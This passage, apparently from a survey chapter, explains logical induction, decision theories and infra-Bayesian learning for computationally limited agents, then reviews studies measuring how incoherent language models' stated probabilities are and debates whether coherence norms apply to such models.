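Garrabrant and colleagues' answer is logical induction, which *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, still presents as one solution to the problem. They imagine a market with a share for every mathematical sentence. A share is worth $1 if its sentence is true and nothing otherwise. The reasoner's credence in a sentence is the price at which it will both buy and sell the share. Meanwhile, a slow process publishes theorems. By day n, for example, it might have published every theorem with a proof of at most n characters.

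Traders are programs that read the prices and place orders. The time a trader takes to compute its strategy for day n may grow no faster than some polynomial in n, such as n². A trader exploits the market if its possible losses stay within a fixed limit while its possible gains grow without limit. A gain or loss is possible if it occurs under some assignment of truth values that the published theorems do not rule out.

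If the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stayed at 50 cents forever, a trader could exploit the market by buying one share a day. The shares might be worthless until the theorem appeared, but after that the trader's profit would grow by 50 cents a day. A trader can also profit from sentences that nobody will ever prove. Suppose "A or B" is a theorem but neither A nor B is. Ten shares of A at 20 cents and ten of B at 30 cents cost $5, and once the theorem appears they are worth at least $10 together.

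A logical inductor is a market that no efficiently computable trader exploits. This condition is weaker than a ban on Dutch books, because it allows sure losses that no efficiently computable trader could find, as well as losses that stay below some limit. The linear program that Andrews uses to find Dutch books requires someone to know all the logical relations between the propositions beforehand, whereas a logical inductor has to discover them.

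### How the algorithm sets prices

Garrabrant and colleagues give an algorithm that produces such a market. It lists the traders by pairing every program with every time limit. If a program hasn't produced a valid order within its limit, it makes no trade that day. The algorithm then makes a copy of each trader for every whole-dollar budget, and scales down each copy's orders so that the copy can't lose more than its budget. It adds the copies together into one large trader, giving the copy of trader k with budget b a weight of 2^(−k−b). Trader k starts trading on day k, so only finitely many are active at once.

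The last step is to choose prices at which the large trader gains almost nothing. We can define an adjustment that raises the price of each share the trader wants to buy and lowers the price of each share it wants to sell, while keeping every price between $0 and $1. Because the algorithm allows only traders whose orders change continuously with the prices, Brouwer's fixed point theorem guarantees that this adjustment leaves some set of prices unchanged. At those prices, the large trader buys only shares that already cost $1 and sells only shares that cost nothing, so it can't profit. The algorithm searches for fractions close enough to these prices that the large trader gains at most 2^(−n) dollars on day n, whatever turns out to be true.

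The large trader's total gain therefore stays below $1, which protects the market from every trader on the list. The copy of trader 3 with a $5 budget has a weight of 1/256, and all the other copies together can lose at most $2. That copy must always gain less than $768, because otherwise the large trader would gain at least 768/256 − 2 = $1. The limit is much higher for traders further down the list, and the copy of trader 100 with the same budget could gain up to about 10³² dollars.

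Continuity also prevents a paradox. Consider a sentence that is true exactly when the price of its own share today is below 50 cents. If a trader bought the share whenever it was below 50 cents and sold it otherwise, no price would be stable. If the trader's orders instead change continuously with the price, then at some price it neither buys nor sells, and the market can settle there. For a series of such sentences with a threshold of 80 cents, the prices settle so close to 80 cents that no efficient trader can tell which side they will fall on.

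### Coherence in the limit

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price of every sentence converges. If a price kept moving below 0.4 and then above 0.6, a trader could keep buying low and selling high. The limiting prices are coherent, with every theorem at 1 and every refutable sentence at 0. Sentences that the axioms neither prove nor refute have limiting prices strictly between 0 and 1.

Convergence alone is easy, since a reasoner could assign 0 to everything and switch to 1 whenever a proof appeared. More impressively, a logical inductor learns patterns before the proofs arrive. Suppose a very slow program outputs 0, 1 or 2 on every input, but no general proof of this exists. Running the program would prove any single case, and the sentences stating the cases are easy to write down. For large n, the inductor assigns the nth sentence a probability close to 1 by day n, even if running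 the program takes vastly longer. If no efficient method can predict the late digits of π, the inductor also learns to assign about 0.1 to the claim that such a digit is a 7.

None of this guarantees anything about prices on a particular day. Changing the prices on finitely many days doesn't stop a market from being a logical inductor, so it could price both A and not-A at 90 cents for its first billion days. No general method can compute how long a theorem's price will take to approach $1, either. Suppose a computable formula gave the day by which the price of any theorem must have risen above any given level short of $1. One could then test whether a sentence is a theorem by searching for a proof while watching for a price that was still too low after the day the formula gave. One of the two would always turn up, because the price of a sentence that isn't a theorem settles below $1. But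 no algorithm can decide what is provable in arithmetic, so no such formula exists.

Garrabrant and colleagues describe their algorithm as theoretically interesting but impractical. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) adds that the theory sets no upper bound on what a limited reasoner can achieve and doesn't usefully estimate how much computation a task needs. The theory therefore can't guide an agent who has only a few hours to decide how to bet on a digit of π.

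### From credences to choices

Scott Garrabrant showed in 2017 that an agent that maximizes expected utility using a logical inductor's credences can keep choosing the worse option. Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between $5 and $10 by estimating how much it will receive if it takes each. A rich trader can place bets that apply only if the agent takes the $10, and use them to push the estimate for that option down to zero. The agent then takes the $5, the bets are void, and the trader loses nothing. The trader can do this in every round, so the agent never discovers its mistake.

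One remedy is for the agent to try each option occasionally at random. These trials can be disastrous, and they can also give misleading evidence. Suppose the agent also receives $100 times the market's probability that it will take the $5. An agent that nearly always took the $5 would get about $105 a round. But the market can't predict the random trials, so taking the $10 in one of them always brings $5 more than taking the $5 would have. The agent therefore learns to take the $10, and ends up with about $10 a round.

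Oesterheld and colleagues instead set a standard for the choices themselves. Their agent faces a series of decisions with rewards between 0 and 1. Each time, it picks an option and estimates its reward. It also considers a list of hypotheses, which are programs that recommend an option and promise a reward. The standard has two parts:

- **No overestimation:** in the long run, the agent's average estimate must not exceed its average reward.
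- **Coverage:** if a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent must test it by following its recommendations, and the rewards in those tests must fall short of the promises by an amount that grows without limit.

Suppose that in every round the agent can take either a certain 0.6 or the value of a new, distant binary digit of π. One hypothesis recommends the 0.6 and promises exactly that reward. Following it always yields the promised amount, so the agent can't keep rejecting it and must eventually estimate its reward to be at least 0.6. To avoid overestimating, the agent must then earn 0.6 on average, which means nearly always taking the certain option. If the certain payment were 0.3, a hypothesis could recommend the digit and promise 0.49. Following it would earn more than 0.49 on average, so the agent would have to learn to choose the digit. By the same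 reasoning, an agent must learn to take $10 instead of $5.

The theory also covers choices that an agent who knows everything could not make consistently. Suppose one option gives a reward of 0.5, and the other gives 1 if the agent's program chooses the first option and 0 otherwise. An agent who knew what it was going to choose would always prefer the option it was not going to choose, so no agent can both know its choice and choose what it prefers. Oesterheld and colleagues count only the rewards the agent receives. The second option gives 0 whenever the agent takes it, so the agent learns to take the first.

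An auction can produce an agent that meets the standard. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, up to the limit of its wealth. The highest bidder determines the choice, pays its bid and collects the reward. Every hypothesis also gets a small allowance. The allowance shrinks over time, but its total grows without limit, so a hypothesis that has bad luck early can bid again. *Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond* (2025) interprets this theory and logical induction as precise versions of the efficient market hypothesis, the idea that nobody can systematically beat the market.

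Like logical induction, the theory constrains an agent only in the long run, so it permits any finite number of terrible choices. Running the auction also takes slightly more computation than the hypotheses are allowed. The theory leaves much undetermined when such agents interact. For example, two of them can learn either to cooperate or to defect in a prisoner's dilemma. Oesterheld and colleagues leave open whether a stronger version of their standard could also make the agent's estimates coherent.

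### When no hypothesis is true

An agent with limited computing power may also be unable to describe the world it lives in. Bayesian learning works best when the agent gives the true hypothesis some positive credence, a condition called realizability. *Embedded Agency* (2019) explains how this condition limits the agent's losses. If the true hypothesis starts with a credence of 1/1024, the agent's total logarithmic penalty is at most 10 bits more than that of someone who knew the truth. Without realizability, the agent is only guaranteed to do nearly as well as its best hypothesis, which may be badly wrong. A real agent can't store a complete model of its world, because it is part of that world, which may also contain more powerful computers.

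Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel developed infra-Bayesianism for this situation. A hypothesis in their theory is a set of possible environments rather than a single one. For instance, one hypothesis might be that every second digit in a sequence is 0, with the other digits left entirely open. It can be true even if the agent could never compute the other digits. The agent chooses a plan by maximin expected utility, so it relies on the regularities it knows and plans for the worst in everything else.

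If the agent conditionalized every member of the set, it would no longer want to carry out such plans. In the example of White's coin, a maximin agent plans to buy the $0.40 ticket on heads whichever label shows, but refuses it after seeing the label and conditionalizing. *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* therefore requires an update rule under which an agent that planned ahead still wants to carry out its plan.

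The infra-Bayesian rule keeps two further pieces of information about each distribution: how likely it made the evidence, and how much the plan would have earned had the evidence been different. Each label has a probability of 1/2 of showing. If "not-X" had shown, buying would have been worth 0.6 − x, where x is the probability of X and can be anything from 0 to 1. After "X" shows, the two options therefore have these values:

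buy: ½(x − 0.4) + ½(0.6 − x) = 0.1

refuse: ½ × 0 + ½(0.6 − x)

| After "X" shows | Worst case after conditionalizing | Worst case under the infra-Bayesian rule |
|---|---|---|
| Buy | −$0.40 | $0.10 |
| Refuse | $0 | −$0.20 |

The agent now buys, as it planned. Gilboa and Schmeidler described a rule of this kind in 1993. Because an updated belief includes the extra information, Kosoy and Appel represent it with an infradistribution, a more general object than a set of probability distributions.

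To be consistent in this way, the agent must let its choice depend on what it would have earned if the other label had shown. Elga objected to the idea that Sally's refusal of one bet could affect whether she could refuse another, and the same objection applies here. A defender can reply that the agent chose the plan because it had the best guarantee, and that abandoning the plan halfway would forfeit that guarantee.

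Recent papers examine how well such agents can learn. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) and *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) study repeated choices in which each option comes with a credal set instead of a known chance of reward. In one algorithm from the 2025 paper, the learner's confidence in each hypothesis changes like the wealth of a gambler who bets against the learner's current estimate. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) reports that its agents do better than standard learning agents in the worst case. Maximin is designed for that case, so someone who cares about average results could still prefer a Bayesian learner.

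*On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) separates two standards for a learner that plays T rounds against an adversary. Both concern regret, which is how far the learner's total reward falls short of what the best option guarantees. A statistically efficient learner has regret that grows more slowly than T, so its average regret per round approaches zero. A regret of √T, for example, is 100 over 10,000 rounds, or 0.01 a round. A computationally efficient learner must also finish its calculations in polynomial time and keep its regret below T raised to a fixed power less than 1, multiplied by a polynomial in the size of the problem. An agent could therefore have enough data to identify the best option but not enough time to do the calculations.

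## How incoherent language models' stated probabilities are

Limited reasoning is in some ways easier to study in a language model, a program trained to predict text, than in a person. A researcher can ask the same model thousands of related questions in separate conversations, so it never sees its earlier answers. A stated probability is the number a model gives when asked how likely something is. Whether or not these numbers reflect beliefs, researchers can test their coherence without waiting to find out what happens.

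### Early tests

Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, asked four models for probabilities involving 24 pairs of events, such as rain and cold weather in England on a random day in 2025. As Costello and Watts had done with people, they added some answers and subtracted others so that coherent probabilities would give 0. One combination adds the probability of A to that of "B but not A", then subtracts that of "A or B". The results deviated from 0 in the same pattern as people's, with larger errors when a combination added more answers than it subtracted. Larger models came closer to 0, but none was coherent.

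The pattern has more than one possible explanation. In the Costello and Watts model, misreading one memory in ten would produce an average of 0.1 for that combination, even if the underlying probabilities were coherent. A language model that answered 0.5 to every question would show a similar pattern, with an average of 0.5 for the combination.

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, tested forecasts with ten checks, each based on a rule that coherent forecasts must satisfy. Their score is the profit a trader could guarantee in a market that sets prices on a logarithmic scale, so the same error scores higher near 0 or 1. Probabilities of 0.5 and 0.6 for an event and its negation score about 0.010, while 0.89 and 0.01 score about 0.057, although both sums are off from 1 by 0.1. The researchers counted a score of 0.01 or more as a failure.

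OpenAI's o1-mini, an early model that reasoned in text before answering, failed the negation check on 58% of questions from forecasting sites and 52% of questions based on news articles. It did better when one event implied another, giving the first too high a probability relative to the second in 27% of cases from forecasting sites and 18% of cases based on news articles.

Less consistent models were usually less accurate, but this depended on the check. For a rule about conditional probabilities, the correlation between inconsistency and the Brier score (lower is better) was 0.92 on the forecasting-site questions and 0.71 on the news questions. For negation, the correlations were 0.60 and −0.36. A model could pass the negation check by answering 50% every time, so a good result on one check is weak evidence of good results on the others.

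### Fifteen models and 100 stock-days

Andrews and Sarkar calculated the largest sure profit, per unit of total stake, that a bettor could make from all of a model's answers together, instead of choosing separate checks. They picked 50 trading dates from August to December 2025 and two stocks for each date, for a total of 100 stock-days. For each stock-day, they gave a model the stock's previous 60 daily returns, measured in standard deviations, and asked it to forecast the next day's return.

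The next return could fall into one of four ranges: below −1, from −1 to 0, from 0 to 1, or 1 and above. Fourteen events combine one, two or three of these ranges, and the model gave a probability for each in a separate session. In one unusually incoherent set of answers, three of the probabilities clashed:

| Next day's return | Stated probability | Bet against the model | After the smallest repair |
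|---|---|---|---|
| From −1 to 0 | 0.4000 | buy a third of a $1 ticket | 0.4111 |
| From 0 to 1 | 0.3833 | buy a third of a $1 ticket | 0.3944 |
| From −1 to 1 | 0.8167 | sell a third of a $1 ticket | 0.8056 |

The first two probabilities should sum to the third, but they sum to 0.7833. The bettor buys the first two tickets for about 26.1 cents and sells the third for about 27.2 cents. Whatever the return, the bettor collects as much on the first two tickets as they owe on the third, so they keep about 1.1 cents. Making the probabilities coherent while keeping the largest single change as small as possible moves each number by about 0.011. Correcting only one of them would require a change of 0.0334.

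Andrews and Sarkar did most of their tests on GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model that anyone can download. The average sure profit a bettor could make from its stated probabilities was 0.0021 per unit staked, and the profit reached 0.01 on 6 of the 100 stock-days. The model answered to four decimal places, so rounding could account for at most 0.00005.

The other 14 models, which included GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5, were all less coherent on average. The least coherent was Mistral Small 3.2, with an average profit of 0.1994, almost a hundred times that of GPT-OSS-120B. Accuracy varied much less, with Brier scores (averaged over events) between 0.197 and 0.216, compared with 0.25 for always answering 0.5.

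The more coherent models nevertheless tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91. This doesn't show that making a model more coherent would make it more accurate, since better training could improve both. Some models' training data may also have included the actual returns, which would have improved their accuracy scores.

The study's breadth is limited because GPT-OSS-120B gave 345,500 of the 365,100 answers, each of the other models answered the 14 questions only once per stock-day, and all the questions were about stock returns. The size of the sure profit depends on which events the researchers ask about, because adding events can increase it but never reduce it.

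Andrews and Sarkar tested whether the connections between events matter as well as their number by comparing sets of eight questions. In some sets, four joint events made up a fifth event, so their probabilities had to sum to its probability. In others, the four joint events were parts of different larger events. When the questions linked two stocks, the sure profit was 0.00097 higher on average for the first kind of set, in which the events were more closely connected.

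### Irrelevant remarks and shared conversations

GPT-OSS-120B became less coherent when the person asking added a remark that had little or no bearing on the forecast. Andrews and Sarkar tried seven such remarks, and most of them significantly increased the sure profit, sometimes about tenfold. The largest increases came from an uninformed guess that the probability was around 70% and from a statement of optimism. Mentioning a phone battery at 70% or a morning coffee also had an effect.

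A remark about optimism might contain some information about the stock, but the probabilities given after it should still be coherent. The 70% remarks may have an effect because the number pulls up the answers for both an event and its negation, but that wouldn't explain the effect of the coffee.

Showing the model how often past returns had fallen into each range made its probabilities more coherent, but telling it to count those returns and use the proportions as a starting point made them much less coherent. Adding a news headline about the company also made them less coherent.

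Asking about all 14 events in one query almost eliminated the incoherence, leaving about as much as rounding would produce. Asking about an event and its negation together also reduced it, but pairing events with weaker logical connections increased it. The model can evidently give coherent numbers when it sees all the questions at once, but the test doesn't show whether it derives every answer from one distribution or adjusts later answers to fit earlier ones.

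Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, compared asking a model questions in separate chats with asking them one at a time in a single chat, where the model could see its previous answers. They used 30 scenarios about future events. Ten paired an event with its negation, ten used six increasingly demanding thresholds, and ten worded the same question in two ways.

In separate chats, violation rates were above 50% for nearly every combination of model and rule. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a 60% probability that Russia would control at least 70% of the Donbass at the end of October 2026, but an 80% probability that it would control at least 75%. In a single chat, the overall rate fell to 10% for Gemini and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma 4. The third model, Qwen 2.5, also improved a lot.

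These rates don't measure the size of the violations, because Filbry and colleagues counted a discrepancy of one percentage point the same as one of twenty. A threshold scenario could also fail in many ways, since any two of its six answers could be in the wrong order. Some of the supposedly equivalent wordings differ in meaning. One pair used "block" and "strike down" interchangeably in a question about courts and restrictions on postal ballots, but a court can block a rule temporarily without striking it down.

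The effect of earlier answers also matters when comparing GPT-5 with people. Shortly before the 2020 presidential election, Huang and colleagues asked Americans how likely Donald Trump and Joe Biden were to win particular states. In *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5*, Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills (2026) put the same 78 questions to GPT-5 in 553 sessions, each time telling it to answer as someone with the age, gender, education and home state of one of the American participants.

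| | People | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Average amount by which the two candidates' chances in a state missed a total of 1 | 0.248 | 0.00004 |
| Conjunctions rated more likely than at least one of their parts | 58.5% | 18.8% |
| Disjunctions rated less likely than at least one of their parts | 57.5% | 18.7% |

GPT-5 was far more coherent than the participants, but it could see its seven most recent answers. The first six questions each asked about one candidate winning one state, so when GPT-5 gave Biden's chances in Ohio, it could see any answer it had already given for Trump there. From the fourteenth question onwards, it could see none of those six answers, which may be why it still made mistakes about conjunctions and disjunctions. The participants also answered the first six questions together, so seeing earlier answers doesn't explain why they did worse. But the result doesn't show that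 GPT-5 would be equally coherent in separate conversations. It may also have known who won the election, although it was told to answer as if the result were not yet known.

### Noise and persistent incoherence

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a model can give different answers to the same question. Averaging repeated answers can remove incoherence caused by this randomness, but it reduced GPT-OSS-120B's incoherence only modestly, because 95% of the model's answers were identical in all five of Andrews and Sarkar's repetitions.

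Averaging helped more in a test of GPT-5.1 with web search. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) took forecasting questions from ForecastBench and had another model write logically related ones. When GPT-5.1 answered them separately, its probabilities for an event and its negation typically added up to about 0.22 more or less than 1. Averaging ten runs reduced violations of rules about totals by 42%, and violations involving nested events by 53%. It would have reduced independent random errors by about 68%, which suggests that part of the incoherence persisted across runs.

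Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, measured the two components separately in seven models. Each problem involves a hidden fact that the model must infer from records. In one, three news sources report on whether a textile plant will close, and one of them, the Vigoum Gazette, may be careful or careless. Given the records, the correct probability that the Gazette is careful is 0.258. The plant has a 0.114 chance of closing if the Gazette is careful and a 0.374 chance if it is careless. By the law of total probability, the overall chance is

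0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307

Potash asked the model for each of the five probabilities in this equation in a separate conversation. He compared its direct answer about the plant with the figure calculated from its other four answers. The gap between them, called the residual, is measured in log-odds, the logarithm of p / (1 − p). Near 50%, a residual of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points.

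For some problems, Potash asked every question in three wordings. Suppose a model's residuals on every problem were 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5. They vary a little, but they are always well above 0, so the incoherence is mostly persistent. If they were −0.4, 0 and 0.4 instead, they would average 0, and the incoherence would be only noise. The average of three residuals still contains some noise, so Potash subtracts a third of the noise variance:

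persistent² = average of (mean residual)² − noise² / 3

The first model has noise of 0.1 and persistent incoherence of about 0.40. The second has noise of 0.4 and persistent incoherence of 0, because Potash counts a negative result as 0.

| Model | Average residual | Persistent incoherence (95% interval) | Noise | Reasoning tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 (0.02 to 0.13) | 0.16 | 400 |
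| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 (0.00 to 0.14) | 0.34 | 500 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27 (0.10 to 0.40) | 0.30 | 16,900 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 (0.00 to 0.32) | 0.51 | 7,200 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 (0.10 to 0.40) | 0.50 | 4,400 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 (0.00 to 0.25) | 0.53 | 6,700 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 (0.15 to 0.48) | 0.64 | 1,100 |

The average residual covers all the problems in one wording, while the next two columns cover only the problems that Potash reworded. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 were the most coherent. Their direct answers differed from the calculated ones by an average of 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points, respectively. The difference between the two models was not statistically significant.

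GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the same average residual, but a larger share of Gemini's was persistent, so averaging several answers should help GLM more. A fixed correction wouldn't help much, because most of the persistent errors varied in direction from problem to problem. DeepSeek was almost exactly coherent on most problems and consistently wrong on a few.

The estimates of persistent incoherence are based on only 83 comparisons per model, so the intervals are wide. The estimate of 0 for Claude Opus 5.5 is compatible with a true value as high as 0.14, and doesn't show that the model is more coherent than GPT-6.1 Sol. Potash also used each wording only once, so "noise" combines the effect of the wording with random variation between answers.

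Longer reasoning did not make the models more coherent. The two most coherent models used the fewest reasoning tokens, the pieces of text a model produces while working towards an answer. Since the models differ in many other ways, Potash also compared the three wordings of each problem within each model. The amount of reasoning a wording led to had almost no correlation with how coherent the answers were (−0.08 to 0.13). This comparison covers only the variation in reasoning at one effort setting per model, so it doesn't show what would happen if a model did not reason at all.

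Reasoning did help in a different kind of test by Filbry and colleagues, which required a definite calculation. Models had to update probabilities from a given starting distribution and a precise description of some experiments, and three that did badly without reasoning came close to the exact answers with it. The models Potash tested also had little trouble when a simple problem gave them every number they needed. Their largest residuals, up to 0.80 for Claude Haiku 5.5, came from problems that described the evidence in words and asked about a claim with several linked parts.

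### Other ways to obtain a probability

A researcher can also obtain a probability without asking a model to state a number, by calculating how likely the model is to begin its answer with "yes" instead of "no". Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, recorded both this probability and the one the model stated when they asked Qwen3.8-27B whether a label applied to a text, and then whether it did not apply.

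On average, the sum of the stated probabilities differed from 1 by 0.122, and the sum of those based on the first word differed by 0.293. The stated probabilities usually added up to more than 1, and the first-word probabilities to less than 1. Measuring one kind therefore can't replace measuring the other.

Li and colleagues also tested Jev, a model designed to return probabilities instead of text. Its answers missed coherence by only 0.064, but that was about five times as much as variation between its repeated answers would explain. When exactly one of three labels had to apply, Jev's three separate probabilities summed to 1.14 on average instead of 1.

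Very confident answers can make a model look more coherent than it is. In *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) asked a Qwen model two-step questions, then asked only the second step with the answer to the first supplied. The model should be at least as confident about the easier question. When they measured confidence by how often 16 sampled answers agreed, the model violated this rule 31% of the time. This figure is based on agreement between samples, not stated probabilities, so it shows incoherent confidence only if such agreement is a good measure of confidence.

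The model's stated confidence violated the rule much less often, largely because it was nearly always close to 0 or 1, and two values near 1 can't differ by much. On another set of questions, the model's stated confidences in incompatible answers to the same question should have added up to 1. Their sum was off by about 5 on average, because several of them were close to 1.

### Calibration, accuracy and repair

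Developers usually judge a model's probabilities by calibration, but calibrated probabilities can be incoherent. Suppose a model gives 0.6 to both an event and its negation in each of two cases. In a third case, it gives 0.6 to a true statement and 0 to its negation. Three of the five statements that received 0.6 are true, and the one that received 0 is false, so the model is perfectly calibrated. Its probabilities are still incoherent, because none of the three pairs sums to 1.

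Incoherence can still help identify unreliable answers. In all seven models in Potash's study, larger residuals were associated with larger errors, with correlations from 0.40 to 0.62. Part of this association is unavoidable, since two conflicting figures for the same probability can't both be right. The residual doesn't show which figure is more accurate. When the two differed greatly, Gemini's calculated figure was closer to the truth in 64% of cases, while Claude Haiku's direct answer was closer in 72%.

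Making a model's answers coherent doesn't necessarily make them more accurate. Paleka and colleagues adjusted the forecasts of a small OpenAI model to satisfy particular coherence checks. The adjusted forecasts did better on those checks, but they weren't reliably better on other checks or reliably more accurate.

Yuan and colleagues compared several ways to repair GPT-5.1's forecasts. Replacing them with the nearest coherent forecasts removed every violation they measured and improved the Brier score by 2.8%. Asking a language model not trained for the task to reconcile the forecasts also removed every violation, but worsened the Brier score by 4.0%. De Finetti's theorem about the nearest coherent probabilities concerns the total score over all the propositions, but Yuan and colleagues scored only the original questions.

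The most accurate forecasts came from a smaller model trained to read GPT-5.1's reasons for each forecast along with the numbers. It removed between 82% and 90% of the incoherence, depending on the measure, and improved the Brier score by 9.3%, compared with 2.7% without the reasons. Like Joshua's knowledge of his coin's chances, the reasons can indicate which of two clashing probabilities to change.

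## Whether these decision theories apply to language models

Researchers who test a model's coherence usually collect its answers in separate conversations and treat them as the opinions of a single agent. But two people can disagree without either being incoherent. In Christensen's example, a husband and wife who disagree are sure to lose money between them, though neither is irrational. If two conversations with a model are more like that couple than like one person, the probability axioms don't require their answers to fit together.

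### What would have the credences

The most obvious candidate for the agent that has the credences is the model as defined by its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. These stay the same from one conversation to the next. Goldstein's *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational* contrasts this candidate with an agent that exists only within one conversation. A model rereads the whole conversation before it produces each word, so its earlier answers can shape its later ones, but a new conversation starts without them. If the agent exists only within one conversation, its credences in rain and no rain must sum to 1, but a credence in rain from one conversation and a credence in no rain from another need not.

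The credences might instead belong to a role. Goldstein cites Murray Shanahan and colleagues, who regard a chatbot as a role-playing device that takes on different characters in response to different prompts. A model might give rain a probability of 0.7 when playing a gloomy farmer and 0.4 when playing a cheerful tour guide, and each character's credences could still be coherent. Andrews therefore recommends assigning the model one role for each batch of questions and testing coherence only within that role.

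Finally, the credences might be internal states that differ from what the model says. Researchers look for these with a probe, a small separate program that reads the model's internal activity as it processes a sentence and estimates whether the model treats the sentence as true. Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, probed 12 models on city locations, medical indications and word definitions. For each statement, the probe gave probabilities that it was true, false or neither. The researchers also probed conditional statements of the form "Given x, P". Making the probabilities for two statements and their conditional coherent required a median adjustment of between 0.015 and 0.062, depending on the subject. Some of that coherence may come from the probes, which learned from labelled examples.

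Dies and colleagues also found signs that these states affect models' answers. A model might assign the same probability to "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway" but also treat "Oslo is in Sweden" as plausible, which makes its belief about Oslo less stable. In 83.3% of the combinations of model and subject, less stable beliefs shifted more on average than more stable beliefs of similar probability when someone challenged them in conversation.

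### Goldstein's argument from next-word prediction

Goldstein argues that the first candidate, the underlying model, can never be fully coherent. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next word, then uses these probabilities to choose one. Suppose A and B cannot both be true, and the model always chooses the most likely answer.

| Question | Probability of "yes" | Probability of "no" | Answer |
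|---|---|---|---|
| Is A true? | 0.4 | 0.6 | no |
| Is B true? | 0.4 | 0.6 | no |
| Is A or B true? | 0.8 | 0.2 | yes |

The probabilities of "yes" are coherent, since 0.4 and 0.4 sum to 0.8, but the three answers contradict one another. Some philosophers think it can be rational to assert one's best guess on each question even if the guesses are inconsistent. Goldstein therefore extends the argument to stated probabilities. Suppose the model divides its confidence among three hypotheses about how likely A and B are:

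| Hypothesis | Model's confidence in it | A | B | A or B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 0.4 | 30% | 40% | 70% |
| P2 | 0.3 | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| P3 | 0.3 | 20% | 10% | 30% |

The most likely answers are 30% for A and 40% for B, both from P1. For "A or B", P2 and P3 agree on 30% and together outweigh P1, so the model answers 30%. If it set betting prices the same way, it would buy $100 tickets on A and B for $30 and $40 and sell one on "A or B" for $30. If either A or B happened, it would receive $100 and owe $100, so it would lose $40 whatever happened. A person with the same uncertainty could average the hypotheses and answer 21% for A, 25% for B and 46% for "A or B", which are coherent.

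Preferences can fail in the same way. Suppose the model has confidence 0.4 that it should rank three options in the order ABC, and 0.2 in each of the orders BCA, CAB and CBA. Asked to compare two options at a time, it gives a probability of 0.6 to preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. If it always picks the more probable option, someone could charge it for a series of swaps that ends where it began. Committees that vote on pairs of options can produce the same kind of cycle. Choosing words at random according to their probabilities makes the inconsistency worse, because the model may then draw on a different hypothesis for each question.

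### Whether the argument fits current models

The argument makes two assumptions about the probabilities of words. One is that these probabilities depend on what the answers mean, so that the probability of "yes" to "Is A true?" equals the probability of "no" to "Is A not true?". Goldstein considers this necessary for ideal rationality. A model could violate this assumption to keep its answers consistent. For example, if "no" is its most likely answer for A and for B, it could give "no" a probability of 1 for "A or B". But it would then predict text less accurately, since people who accept A usually also accept "A or B".

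The other assumption is that the model is uncertain enough about what to answer. If its confidence in P1 were 0.6 instead of 0.4, its most likely answers would be 30%, 40% and 70%, which are coherent. Its answers would also be coherent if it put nearly all its probability on the averages, which are 21%, 25% and 46%. Goldstein doubts that this can happen, because training discourages extreme predictions and the training text contains varied claims about likelihood. This is reasonable for models that only imitate text, but developers train most current models further, and many reason in writing before they answer. A model that has just written out the calculation of an average can be almost certain which number comes next.

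Measurements also suggest that a model's incoherence can be small. In Goldstein's example, the bettor gains $40 on three $100 tickets, or about 0.133 per unit of total stake. That is roughly sixty times the average for GPT-OSS-120B's stock forecasts. The argument therefore doesn't establish how incoherent a model must be. It does support the weaker conclusion that a model whose words are sampled at random and never quite certain will sometimes contradict itself.

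Goldstein accepts that a model could in principle be coherent within one conversation. If A and B are mutually exclusive and a model has already given 30% for A and 40% for B, it can use those answers to give "A or B" the 70% that coherence requires. This agrees with the finding that GPT-OSS-120B became more coherent when all its questions appeared together. Goldstein compares such a model to a resolute chooser. It is then unclear whether the earlier answers make the model's beliefs coherent or merely override beliefs that remain incoherent.

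Coherent beliefs might also be hidden inside the model. Goldstein imagines a person trapped in a language model who controls only the probabilities of words, and who could have coherent credences even though the model's answers were incoherent. He replies that the internal states researchers have found are not beliefs, because beliefs combine with desires to produce actions, whereas a model's words depend only on how probable they are. He grants that a network could develop something like beliefs and desires internally, but thinks its outputs would still lack the coherence of rational action. This second reply is weaker if the outputs are nearly coherent.

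*Strong hallucinations from negation and how to fix them* (Asher and Bhar, 2024) separately proves that a probability distribution over strings of words cannot behave like one over propositions. If a model gives any probability to other strings, its probabilities for a sentence and its negation sum to less than 1. The model also can't give every logical truth a probability of 1, because the probabilities of all strings sum to 1. However, the proof concerns how likely a model is to produce a sentence, and a model could be unlikely to produce a sentence that it would confidently accept if asked.

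### Whether coherence norms bind a model

In *Are language models rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) ask whether a language model can be irrational at all. A toaster can't be, because no standard of rationality applies to it. They argue that a state is a belief only if being false makes it defective. If you aren't a chef, believing that you are one is defective, but imagining it is not. On this view, a model that has only learned to predict text has internal states that serve to match the text, whether or not the text is true, so it has no beliefs and is not required to be coherent.

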